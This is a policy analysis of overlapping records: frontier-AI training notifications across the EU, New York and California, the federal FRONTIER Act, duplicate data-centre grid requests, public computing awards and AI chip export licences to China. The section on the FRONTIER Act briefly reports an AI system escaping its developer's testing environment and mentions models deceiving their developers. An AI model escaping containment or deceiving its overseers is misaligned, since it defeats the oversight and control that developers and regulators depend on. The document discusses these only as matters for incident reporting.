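Suppose a private developer in California, with $2 billion in annual revenue, plans a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. It has 100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their theoretical peak, and it intends to sell the model in the EU and in all three states. The run takes about 88 days. It passes 10^25 FLOP on the third day and 10^26 on the thirtieth. The developer owes the following:

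- The European Commission receives a notice, probably before the run starts. If the developer has signed the Commission's voluntary code of practice, the AI Office also receives a safety report on the model by the time it goes on sale.
- DIGIT receives the disclosure statement and, every three months unless it agrees another schedule, a summary of the developer's assessments of risk from internal use.
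- California's Office of Emergency Services receives the same kind of summary, also every three months by default.
- Illinois applies its own version of California's requirements and, from 2028, the audit.
- The public gets a safety framework and a transparency report on the developer's website. One set of documents should satisfy both California and New York.

A serious accident would add an incident report to each authority.

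Now suppose that the same developer has no larger model and does a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which takes about 15 days. The Commission still receives a notice, but the developer has no obligations to the three states because the model is below their thresholds. New York, however, also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) done after the run, so another 6 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning would raise the total to 1.1 × 10^26 and bring the model under the state's act.

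For the larger run, the records of the three authorities compare as follows.

| | European Commission | New York's DIGIT | California's Office of Emergency Services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's name | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Owners | Not required | Yes | Not required |
| Computation used in training | Yes | Not required | Not required |
| Training time and energy | On request | Not required | Not required |
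| Summary of internal-use risk | No separate summary | Every three months | Every three months |
| Deadline for a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Who else may receive reports | Foreign regulators that have a confidentiality agreement with the EU | Other government bodies | The legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies" |

Only the developer's name appears in all three columns, and even the name may differ if an Irish subsidiary notifies the Commission while its American parent registers in New York.

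No authority has to give its copy to another. DIGIT may pass incident reports and risk summaries to "other governmental entities", which is broad enough to include California, but that power doesn't expressly cover the disclosure statement. California's list of permitted recipients most naturally means the state's own agencies. New York can therefore probably send California a report that California couldn't send to New York. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports over a platform that financial regulators already use. That would suit New York because DIGIT is part of a financial regulator.

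The three sets of records can differ even when everyone follows the rules. California and New York count the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, but a company that has signed the EU's code of practice has to report the theft to the AI Office within five days even if nobody is hurt.

The computation figures can differ too. Under guidelines from 2025, the Commission counts computation used to generate synthetic training data, which New York's definition doesn't mention. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP for training and 2 × 10^25 for synthetic data, its EU notice will show 1.1 × 10^26, while New York may regard the model as under its threshold. An official who compared the EU notice with New York's registry might wrongly suspect the developer of failing to register.

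All of these filings are notifications, so they lead to inconsistent records rather than conflicting authorisations. As a result, officials will be slow to notice a problem or will investigate one that doesn't exist.

### The federal reporting duty that lapsed

The United States briefly required companies to report large training runs. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect the reports under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies had to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including their training plans, how they protected the weights and the results of safety tests. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second also had to report its location and computing power.

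That cluster threshold is about 100,000 H100s counting 16-bit operations, or 50,000 counting 8-bit ones. Both figures are far above the 750 chips that matter under BIS's November 2026 rule. The cluster threshold also fits the model threshold fairly well, since a cluster that size could perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days at its theoretical peak.

BIS ran a pilot survey in 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. The rule would have required companies to report every quarter on their current activity and their plans for the next six months. Belfield wrote that same month that American companies already had to report frontier runs, large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, but the rule on foreign cloud jobs was also only a proposal.

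Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and BIS never made the reporting rule final. Under the rule, BIS would have held notices of training runs and a list of the largest American clusters alongside its export licences for chips. No American office has held all three since, and Executive Order 14409, Trump's order on frontier models, relies on voluntary cooperation.

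### The FRONTIER Act and federal pre-emption

A House bill would create a federal registry, again in the Commerce Department. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees the same day. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to file a disclosure statement with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The statement has nearly the same contents as New York's, with annual renewal, a public list of filers and a penalty of $10,000 a day, and neither statement has an entry for computation.

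The bill uses the same 10^26 threshold as the states but defines a large developer as one that, over the previous three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A start-up with $90 million in revenue and $1.5 billion in AI spending over those three years would have to register under the bill but not in New York. A company that had $600 million in revenue last year and spent $700 million on AI over three years would have to register only in New York.

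The bill also defines a critical safety incident more broadly, covering any theft of weights and any loss of control of a model, even if nobody is hurt. In the announcement of the bill by Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. The bill would require developers to report such an escape. Under the New York and California definitions, an escape that hurt nobody would count only if the model had also deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

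State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports. The bill doesn't give this option to bodies such as DIGIT or California's Office of Emergency Services, which would need another way to get the reports.

Section 9 is the disputed part. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office says the section would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning transparency, auditing or incident reporting on catastrophic risk, and is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. Pre-emption, where federal law displaces state law, was already contentious in June, when Obernolte and Trahan released an earlier draft. That draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

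Supporters want one set of rules. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reported Houchin's warning that the country could fall behind China through "a patchwork of fifty different state laws". Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, opposed any attempt to restrict what states can do. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called state lawmakers "a backstop for tech accountability" during the years when Congress had stalled.

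The filings described here are less fragmented than the word "patchwork" suggests. California and New York accept the same published documents, and filing a list of owners and addresses twice costs a company of this size almost nothing. The complaint about fragmentation has more force after an accident, when a developer still working out what happened has to meet different deadlines and definitions. New York's act already offers a remedy that doesn't require pre-emption. DIGIT may designate a federal reporting rule at least as strict as New York's, and a developer can then comply by following that rule and sending DIGIT a copy of each report.

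The bill's terms are still changing. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. By mid-November the bill had 11 bipartisan co-sponsors, according to Crowell & Moring. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, wrote on 1 December that Trahan was reworking it to pre-empt only state laws less stringent than the federal one, and that Obernolte had not signed on. H.R. 9925 expires when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so its supporters will then have to introduce a new bill in a Democratic-controlled House.

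Trahan's version would leave more registries in place, and someone would have to decide what "less stringent" means. If the federal deadline stayed at 72 hours, California's 15 days would plainly be less stringent. New York's deadline would match the federal one, but its definition of an incident would be narrower.

### The case for a registry of models

None of the American registries described so far lists models alongside the computation used to develop them. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed that each national government keep a registry that does. Developers would enter every qualifying model before releasing it to the public, then confirm or update the entry twice a year. Each entry would give the computation used in training and afterwards, the model's size, its training data, general information about the hardware and the results of safety tests.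 Regulators would not license models or set standards through the registry. They would fine developers that failed to register, and businesses would have to check that any frontier model they used was registered.

McKernon and colleagues argue largely by comparison. The EU's REACH regulation requires companies to register chemicals they produce or import in quantities above one tonne a year, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversees a national registry of products that contain radioactive material. McKernon and colleagues find it odd that frontier models face less oversight than these products. They also say that governments can't write sensible new rules, or enforce rules on particular models, without knowing which models exist and who is responsible for them.

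That last claim seems right, and the EU's list of models already partly meets it. The comparison with chemicals is weaker, because a tonne of a known substance stays about as dangerous from year to year, while developers keep finding ways to get more capable models from the same amount of computation. Sara Hooker argues similarly in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Belfield, who favours thresholds, concedes that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would weaken the case for them. A registry could still work if officials kept revising the threshold, but the FRONTIER Act would only let them raise it.

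A registry that developers fill in only before public release will also miss models that a company uses only internally. California and New York now ask about such internal use every three months. The EU's notice comes earlier and would cover such a model if the developer planned to sell it in Europe.

McKernon and colleagues want a registry that is both minimal and confidential, but their list has eleven kinds of information, including the model's architecture and the origin of its training data. That database would be very valuable to a rival company or a foreign intelligence service. Dropping those two entries would make compute little harder to track. The hardware entry matters more. If it gave the type of chips, their number and the site, officials could compare a training run with licence files and electricity records. But the entry calls for "general information", which might include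 none of the three.

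## Overlapping requests for data-centre power and public computing time

Electricity records can help officials check a developer's account of its hardware, but only once a data centre is running. Until then, the main electricity record is a request to connect to the grid, and a developer planning one data centre can file several. Researchers who want free computing time from public programmes can also file several requests for one project. Neither group knows which office will approve a request, or when, and filing another is a small burden compared with waiting.

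Suppose a developer wants one 300-megawatt data centre. It files with four utilities and plans to build wherever it gets power first. Each utility records a credible request, and together they record 1,200 megawatts. Only the developer knows that it will withdraw three of the requests. Filing this way is sensible for the developer, but it makes every queue longer, which gives the next developer more reason to do the same.

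No one has granted any of these requests yet. A duplicate authorisation would exist only if two of the utilities each reserved 300 megawatts for this developer. Duplicate requests waste engineers' time and distort forecasts, while duplicate grants keep capacity from other customers, who may also end up paying for power lines that nobody uses.

### How a request moves through the Texas system

Texas has the largest documented volume of requests. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, told the state Senate on 29 July 2026 that large customers had asked to connect 474 gigawatts, about 90 per cent of it for data centres, according to POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026). ERCOT's record demand is 91 gigawatts. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports more than 1,800 requests, so the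 average is about 260 megawatts.

A developer starts with the local utility. For requests of 75 megawatts or more, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) requires the developer to pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that it controls the site and make a financial commitment towards the lines it will need. The utility then passes the request to ERCOT, which has to work out whether the wider network can carry the load.

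ERCOT used to study each project separately, a method that had become "lengthy and repetitive", Utility Dive reported. In June 2026 Texas's Public Utility Commission approved a joint study, Batch Zero, for projects of 75 megawatts and up. Developers had to post security of $50,000 per megawatt to take part. POWER gives the deadline as 10 July, while Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) gives 24 July for most projects. The study is supposed to allocate each project a number of megawatts for every year from 2028 to 2032. ERCOT had planned to finish it in April 2027 and confirm the allocations by June.

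The developer also needs permits from other offices. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality handles state environmental permits and does not need to know whether the applicant is asking for power at three other sites.

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the queue. ERCOT suspended Batch Zero the same day and stopped giving large data centres and cryptocurrency mines approval to switch on. On 21 September, according to National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026), Abbott told the environmental commission to stop issuing permits to data centres until ERCOT had finished the audit. The commission was issuing permits again by 16 November, before the audit was complete. As of 28 November there was no public sign that ERCOT had resumed approvals. A developer could therefore get an environmental permit for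 a site without knowing whether the site would ever have grid power.

### Asking applicants about their other requests

Senate Bill 6 requires a developer to tell the utility whether it is pursuing a "substantially similar" request elsewhere in Texas whose approval would lead it to withdraw, delay or materially change this one. The developer may withhold or anonymise commercially sensitive details. Utilities may share the answer only with the Public Utility Commission and ERCOT, so two utilities can't compare what a shared customer has told them, and ERCOT is the natural body to combine the answers.

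The law requires applicants to disclose only whether they have filed duplicate requests, not how many, so ERCOT can't tell from the answers alone how much power the proposed data centres would need. For example, ERCOT might receive 100 requests of 300 megawatts each, 30 gigawatts in all, with every applicant answering yes. If each request has exactly one duplicate, the requests represent 50 data centres and 15 gigawatts. If each developer has filed the same request in four places, they represent 25 data centres and 7.5 gigawatts.

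Having each applicant report how many alternative requests it has would fix this without revealing any names. ERCOT could then divide each request by that number plus one. The developer with four sites would report three alternatives at each, so ERCOT would count each request as 75 megawatts, for a correct total of 300. The commission could presumably ask for the number by rule, since the law sets only the minimum that developers must disclose.

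Under the commission's March 2026 proposal, applicants would have answered this question at the intermediate agreement stage, after the utility had already spent time on their request, according to Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*. A delay would also have had to last at least a year to count.

The disclosure covers only requests within Texas. An earlier version of the bill from the Texas Legislature (2025) asked about similar requests "inside or outside this state", but the final law dropped "or outside". A developer with requests in both Abilene and Columbus, Ohio, can therefore truthfully tell its Texas utility that it has no similar request in the state. Out-of-state duplicates are probably common, because a company looking for the fastest connection has little reason to look in only one state, but nobody has to record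 them.

Whether a request is a duplicate depends on what the developer intends. A large technology company that files ten requests may want ten data centres, while a smaller company may file ten to get one. Grouping requests by owner would show which ones to ask about, but not which are spare. It would also be hard to prove afterwards that a developer had lied about what it would have done if another utility had approved its request.

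### What the audit has counted

Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update* describes two separate checks that ERCOT is running. One tests whether the statements that got a project into Batch Zero were true. ERCOT questions developers through their utilities and can remove a project if a statement was materially false or the developer doesn't answer in time. ERCOT also planned to review evidence from a sample of applicants, such as equipment orders, land agreements and contracts with the eventual users.

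The other check covers data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 25 megawatts or more that are not yet running. It collects information on water, on-site power, public subsidies, effects on neighbours and ownership. The ownership information is useful for finding duplicates because developers often set up a separate company for each site, so the name on a request may not identify the parent company. With ownership data, ERCOT could list all requests from the same parent.

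It's unclear whether ERCOT will do this, and outsiders probably won't be able to. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reported on 3 December that more than 250 projects, 95 per cent of those in the audit, had answered ERCOT's questions. But when ERCOT asked developers of more than 400 projects to let it publish their energy use, water use, noise levels and coordinates, only six were willing. ERCOT has since offered to publish the county instead of the coordinates. Its findings are due on 10 December, and the commission is to discuss them a week later.

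In September, before finishing the audit, ERCOT provisionally sorted the projects for Batch Zero. The averages below are calculated from the results reported in National Law Review.

| ERCOT's category | Projects | Gigawatts | Average size (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base load (top tier) | 204 | 66.4 | 325 |
| Studied load (second tier) | 158 | 127.9 | 809 |
| Excluded from Batch Zero | 373 | 302.2 | 810 |
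| Total | 735 | 496.5 | 676 |

The total includes less than half as many projects as the August queue but 22 gigawatts more, so ERCOT must have used different criteria for the two counts.

The 61 per cent of capacity that ERCOT excluded from Batch Zero is a poor estimate of duplicate or speculative requests. A developer with only one site, who fully intended to build there, could be excluded for not posting security or lacking a qualifying study. A developer with enough cash could post security at two sites and have both in the top tiers. The duplicates among the 194 gigawatts that ERCOT kept are the ones that could become duplicate grants.

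Queues also overstate demand because data centres tend to ask for more power than they use. ERCOT's 2025 forecast assumed they would draw only about half of what they requested. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the Public Utility Commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". He is surely right, but neither he nor ERCOT appears to have published a figure for how much of that load comes from counting the same data centre twice.

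The Public Utility Commission of Texas has tried to keep such requests out of forecasts. In slides from October 2025, it described a rule to exclude "phantom" load (Public Utility Commission of Texas, 2025), which it adopted in February 2026. Under the rule, ERCOT counts a project only if the utility has a signed agreement or a letter from one of its officers. The letter must be based on factors such as the developer's financial commitments, control of the site and disclosure of duplicate requests. The rule improves the forecast but leaves duplicate requests in the queue.

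In July Abbott recommended that data centres register with both the commission and ERCOT. Unless the two registers used the same identifier for each project and owner, Texas would still have the problem of matching their records.

### Making applicants commit money

Requests to AEP Ohio for data-centre power fell by more than half after they became more expensive. The utility, which serves the Columbus area, stopped signing up new data centres in 2023, and requests reached about 30 gigawatts. In July 2025 the state regulator approved a tariff under which a large new data centre must pay for at least 85 per cent of the power it signs up for, even if it uses less, for up to 12 years. When AEP Ohio took requests again on those terms, they totalled about 13 gigawatts.

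Developers dropped 17 gigawatts of requests, or 57 per cent, once requests cost them real money. Some of these must have been duplicate requests from developers with other sites. Others will have come from speculators with no tenant or financing, or from developers who moved real projects to cheaper states. AEP Ohio didn't publish a breakdown, and the remaining 13 gigawatts may also contain duplicates.

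The terms in Texas are lighter. The developer with four 300-megawatt sites would post $15 million for each to enter Batch Zero, or $60 million in total. But Senate Bill 6 provides for utilities to refund all or part of this security when a developer withdraws, after deducting what it owes. If the developer gets all of it back, the three spare requests cost it only the interest on $45 million, which at 8 per cent is $3.6 million a year, plus $300,000 in study fees. At 1,400 watts per chip, a 300-megawatt site holds more than 200,000 H100s, which cost billions of dollars, so a developer would readily pay a few million to have them running six months earlier.

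The commission's March proposal included a non-refundable connection fee, which would have made spare requests more expensive. DiGangi (2026) reported in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* that the commission dropped the fee from the rule it adopted on 18 September and gave developers more time to meet their deadlines for switching on.

Texas may recover some of the lost ground later. On 5 November the commission's staff proposed a standard connection contract that would require developers to make non-refundable contributions to transmission equipment and pay a minimum bill based on their contracted peak demand. This would make it expensive to hold two grants but would not deter developers from making two requests. The contract would also let ERCOT reassign a developer's capacity in certain circumstances.

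The staff have asked whether developers should be allowed to transfer these contracts at all. If transfers are allowed, a developer that wins power at two sites could sell one contract to somebody who wants the capacity. But developers would also have a new reason to file as many requests as they could afford.

Other states have taken Ohio's approach further. K&L Gates' *Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission Adopts Model Interconnection Tariff For Large Load Customers* (2026) describes contracts that last at least five years after a site reaches full demand, with minimum charges owed even if the customer shuts down. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) considered mandatory registration, feasibility studies and several other remedies, and concluded that tariffs of this kind were the strongest tool available to protect utilities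 and their customers from the cost of failed projects.

That conclusion concerns who pays for unused power lines, and Ohio's experience suggests the tariffs also shorten queues. As a way to filter out duplicate requests, however, they favour wealthy companies. Texas's March proposal accepted cash, a letter of credit from a major American bank, or a guarantee from a parent company with an investment-grade credit rating. A company like Google can provide any of these at four sites, while a small developer may be unable to provide one for its only good site. Such requirements remove requests from developers who are short of money, who aren't necessarily the ones who filed duplicates.

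Some of the new rules add nearby sites together, which addresses a different problem from duplicate requests. Pennsylvania's model tariff applies to a single customer of 50 megawatts and to a group of closely located customers that together reach 100. New York's grid operator proposes to treat sites as one if they are within two miles of each other and close together on the network. These clauses catch developers who split one project into several small requests to stay under a threshold. The developer in the four-site example instead presents one project as four full-sized ones, which may be hundreds of miles apart.

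### Queues in different regions

No organisation has ERCOT's role for the whole country. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate electricity transmission, told six regional grid operators to justify their rules for large customers or change them. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) finds that their proposals use similar tools, such as deposits and proof that a project is ready, but don't form a national system.

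PJM, which runs the grid in Pennsylvania, Virginia, most of Ohio and several other states, proposes a Large Load Registry that would record how much power existing large customers use, so that PJM can study any increase above that baseline. Because the registry would cover customers who already have power, it would not help identify a developer with requests in Ohio, Texas and Indiana. MISO, the Midcontinent grid operator, plans a public dashboard that may help outsiders follow the totals in its region.

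For now, a developer that spreads its requests across regions can be fairly sure that only its own staff have the full list. Federal bills on data-centre reporting could eventually give one office a view of every region.

### Public computing time

Public computing programmes ask applicants for a proposal and usually no deposit. Overlapping requests are also less clearly a problem for computing time than for power. Suppose a university team needs 20,000 chip-hours to train a model, and two programmes each award it 20,000. The team can train the model with one award and use the other for work that no reviewer approved, or let it lapse while the programme turns someone else away. But if the team needs 40,000 and neither programme gives out more than 20,000, combining the two awards is a reasonable way to run one experiment. The published lists of awards would look the same in both cases, each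 showing the same team name, project title and 20,000 hours.

In the United States, the main programme besides NAIRR is ACCESS, which the NSF funds to allocate time on university supercomputers. It awards credits that researchers exchange for hours on particular machines. A researcher can lead several smaller projects at once but only one in the largest class, Maximize. Applicants for that class must also describe the other computing they can use, so that reviewers can judge whether they need more.

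NAIRR applicants log in with an ACCESS account and apply through the same software as ACCESS applicants, so staff should be able to find one person's awards in both programmes. Texas utilities cannot match requests for power in this way. Staff would still miss cloud credits that a team got directly from Amazon, or a cluster in the team's own department. Many double awards will be harmless, because NAIRR also offers cloud services and access to commercial AI models, which a team may want alongside ordinary supercomputer time.

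In Europe, separate bodies can allocate time on the same supercomputer. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and member countries buy supercomputers together, allocates up to half of the time on LUMI, in Finland. The countries that helped to pay for LUMI allocate the rest under their own rules. A Finnish team can therefore apply to both EuroHPC and its national programme for hours on the same chips. The two panels may not notice the overlap, but the centre that runs LUMI could, because it has an account for each award.

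EuroHPC offers companies working on AI from 5,000 chip-hours for a first trial to 50,000 or more for later projects, so a second award is often just the next step up. The UK's AI Research Resource, which includes Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, has a similar entry route called Gateway that offers up to 10,000 hours over three months. British researchers can also apply to some EuroHPC calls because the UK joined in 2024.

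Companies in the EU also face a limit on state aid, which may include free computing time from a government. A government can usually give such aid without formal approval if the firm gets no more than €300,000 of small aid from that country over three years. The limit covers aid to the whole corporate group from every agency in the country. Since January 2026, governments have had to enter this small aid in a central register. If an hour on a chip is worth €2, the limit allows 150,000 hours, and an official could use the register to see how much of the limit a company had used. The register covers companies, so it provides little information about universities, which get most of the public computing time.

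India's AI mission takes applications through one government portal and pays up to 40 per cent of an approved user's bill with private cloud companies. Users owe the rest, so they have little reason to seek a second award for computing they don't need. Like Ohio's electricity tariff, this discourages duplicate requests without anyone having to investigate them. The portal doesn't cover machines built under the separate National Supercomputing Mission, though, so a researcher could hold time under both missions.

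| Programme | What the recipient gets | Another public source for the same work | Where an overlap could show up |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACCESS (US) | Credits for hours on university machines | NAIRR | Shared application system |
| NAIRR pilot (US) | Hours, cloud services and access to AI models | ACCESS | Shared application system |
| EuroHPC (EU and partners) | Hours on jointly owned machines | National shares of the same machines | Accounts at the computing centre; the small-aid register for companies |
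| AI Research Resource (UK) | Hours on Isambard-AI and Dawn | EuroHPC | Comparison of award lists |
| IndiaAI Mission | Discount on private cloud computing | National Supercomputing Mission | Comparison of award lists |

The last column lists where someone could look. None of the five programmes appears to publish how it checks applicants' statements about their other awards, or how often it rejects applicants because of those awards.

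Chinese cities issue vouchers that pay part of a company's computing bill. Shenzhen's cover up to half of a contract for AI training, or 60 per cent for start-ups, to a maximum of 10 million yuan. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of computing vouchers in 2025. A company with offices in both cities has a reason to apply in each, because two half-price vouchers would cover the whole of a 10 million yuan contract. City subsidy rules commonly bar a second payment for the same project, and often let the applicant take the higher of the two. One city can enforce this fairly easily within its own borders, but officials in two cities would have to compare invoices, which China's national electronic invoicing system should make possible.

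No audit appears to have measured how often public computing awards overlap in any of these countries. The nearest evidence comes from research grants. Harold Garner and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2013 that they had used software to compare the summaries of more than 600,000 grants from American funders, then read the closest matches themselves. They found 167 pairs that might be double funding, or about one grant in 2,000. The true rate may well be higher, because an applicant trying to get two grants for the same work could reword the summary. Computing awards could also overlap far more often than grants, since a proposal for computing time takes days to write and a grant application can take months.

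Someone could repeat the exercise for computing quite cheaply, because ACCESS, NAIRR and EuroHPC publish lists of the projects they support, with titles and usually the lead researcher's name. The software would only find possible overlaps, and someone with the full proposals would then have to read them to see whether both awards covered the same hours.

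## How duplicate and conflicting authorisations arise

A developer that asks four utilities for the same 300 megawatts knows what it is doing. Duplicate and conflicting grants can also arise when nobody intends them. Each office can follow its own rules, and their decisions can still exceed a limit or contradict one another. This can happen in four main ways:

- Each supplier counts only its own sales against a limit that should apply to the recipient.
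- Two offices grant from the same remaining balance at once.
- One company appears in the records under several names.
- One body grants what another body restricts.

In November 2026, a congressional committee published licences for AI chips bound for China, which makes it possible to look for these failures in real records.

### One limit, several suppliers

The Diffusion Rule allowed small buyers 26.9 million TPP a year. If a company ordered 1,600 H100s from each of three server makers, each order would come to 25.6 million TPP, at 16,000 per chip, and each server maker could truthfully say that the order was within the limit. The company would end up with 4,800 chips and 76.8 million TPP, nearly three times the allowance.

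If each seller counts only its own sales, the effective limit is the official one multiplied by the number of sellers, so a company with ten suppliers could buy 269 million TPP. Competing sellers don't usually show each other their order books, and doing so could breach competition law. A regulator could make the buyer certify its total to every seller, but the control would then depend on a statement from the party with the most to gain from understating it.

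A regulator could instead divide the limit among the sellers. With three sellers, each could supply a customer with just under 9 million TPP, or 560 chips. Customers would stay within the limit, but one that bought from only one seller would get a third of its allowance, and the regulator would have to redo the division whenever a new seller entered the market. If the regulator doesn't divide the limit, sellers must report even small sales before delivery so that the regulator can track each buyer's total.

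### One balance, two offices

Suppose a programme has 300 units left to allocate, and its Boston and Denver offices can both grant them. On Monday, Boston sees a balance of 300 and starts reviewing a request for 200. On Tuesday, Denver also sees 300 and starts reviewing another request for 200. Both offices approve on Friday. They have now granted 400 units when only 300 were available, although each decision was correct given the figure the office had.

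The register may then hide the mistake. If each office subtracts its own 200 from the 300 it read and enters the result, the register will show 100 units left when the programme is 100 short. A third office could then grant those 100 as well. Programmers call this a lost update, and it can happen in a single shared database even when both offices, like Boston and Denver here, read the same accurate number.

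Reserving the units when a review starts prevents over-allocation. Boston's request would reduce the balance to 100 on Monday, and Denver would see on Tuesday that it couldn't approve 200. Reservations need an expiry date, though, or applicants who never go ahead will block everyone behind them, much as spare requests do in the queues for grid power.

The risk of overcommitment grows with the time between checking how much of a cap remains and recording the grant. BIS expected about 100 applications a year under its January 2026 rule. If each took the full 90 days, about 25 would be open at any moment, all counting towards the same cap on H200s for China. A running total would prevent an overcommitment only if it included approvals, but the rule states its cap in terms of shipments, which were still zero in May 2026.

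### One company, several names

Large companies buy through subsidiaries for ordinary reasons such as tax, financing and local law. If officials apply a limit to each name, a group with five subsidiaries gets five allowances. Under the 26.9 million limit, the group could buy about 8,400 H100s, and a single seller could supply all of them without noticing a problem.

Differing company names cause conflicting authorisations as well as duplicates. An official checking an application against a list of restricted companies may search for "ByteDance", the Chinese company that created TikTok, and find nothing because the application names a subsidiary, Beijing Zitiao Network Technology. Officials can avoid this by recording every buyer's ultimate parent, if they can identify it.

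A subsidiary's location can also keep its purchases out of the records. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that an 18-month enforcement gap may have let Chinese firms buy chips from Nvidia's Blackwell line, the generation after the H200, without licences before BIS issued its May 2026 guidance on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Trump administration officials disputed that there had been a gap. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank, pointed out that the guidance let firms that had bought chips without a licence keep operating them until further notice. Unlicensed purchases leave no entry in BIS's licence files, whether or not they were legal, so adding up those files would give too low a total for any group that bought chips this way.

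### One body grants, another restricts

Sometimes an office grants an authorisation because it doesn't know about another body's restriction. A shared database, or a duty to check one, would fix that. Other times the office knows about the restriction but disagrees with it or applies a different legal test. More data won't help in those cases, and somebody has to decide which body prevails.

Conflicting authorisations leave the recipient with a permission it may not be able to use. Chinese buyers of H200s, for example, need approval from both Washington and Beijing. James (2026) reported in August, in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, that China had allowed the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent case by case. Beijing required each company to keep most of its US-licensed allowance outside mainland China. But the American rule then in force was harsher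 on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries than on their head offices. Sending the chips to Hong Kong may have satisfied both governments, since American export rules treat it as part of China. Otherwise, a company that obeyed Beijing would have needed a kind of licence that Washington refused by default.

Better record-sharing would not have removed this conflict. Beijing wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, while the Trump administration argued that selling American chips to those companies would slow Chinese competitors.

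### The chip licences that Congress published

The Export Control Reform Act requires the Commerce Department to provide licensing information when the chair or senior minority member of the relevant committee asks for it, according to the office of Congressman Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said in July 2026 that the department had given Congress a confidential list of H200 applications and their status, The Standard reported in *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*. The committee can publish such information if it determines that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. Brian Mast, its chair, used that power on 19 November.

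Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). BIS approved 879,868 of them, or about 26 per cent, between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026). The applications came mainly from Nvidia, for the H200, and AMD, for the comparable MI325X.

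Mathur also lists some of the individual approvals, which the table groups by parent company: ByteDance, Tencent (which owns the messaging service WeChat), the ride-hailing company DiDi, and Alibaba (best known for online shopping).

| Group | Chips approved from Nvidia | Chips approved from AMD | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | About 75,000, for Beijing Zitiao Network Technology | About 150,000 |
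| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000, for Orient Power Holdings | 150,000 |
| DiDi | 24,780, for Beijing Didi Infinity Technology and Development | 75,000, for "Beijing DiDi" | 99,780 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | None | 75,000 |

The figure of 75,000 chips appears too often to be a coincidence. In March, The Business Times' *US mulls capping Nvidia H200 sales at 75,000 per Chinese customer* said that officials had discussed such a cap, and that AMD's chips would count towards it. In May, Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) cited two people who said the licence terms let each approved customer buy up to 75,000. The best evidence that officials enforced a limit is Alibaba, which wanted about 950,000 chips and got 75,000, as Eastland and Ford reported in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*.

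A per-customer limit very probably applied, but it doesn't seem to have covered both suppliers combined. Tencent got 75,000 chips from each. Under the limit as officials described it in March, ByteDance and Tencent would each be 75,000 chips over and DiDi 24,780 over, a total of about 175,000 chips, or a fifth of everything BIS approved.

Officials may have decided after March to give each supplier its own limit, or they may have applied a single limit to each named buyer. The published approvals fit both explanations, because in all three groups the AMD approval went to a different name from the Nvidia one. A group with two Nvidia approvals under two names would help to settle it, but Mathur describes no such case. It is less likely that BIS failed to notice, because it had both sets of applications and there weren't many of them.

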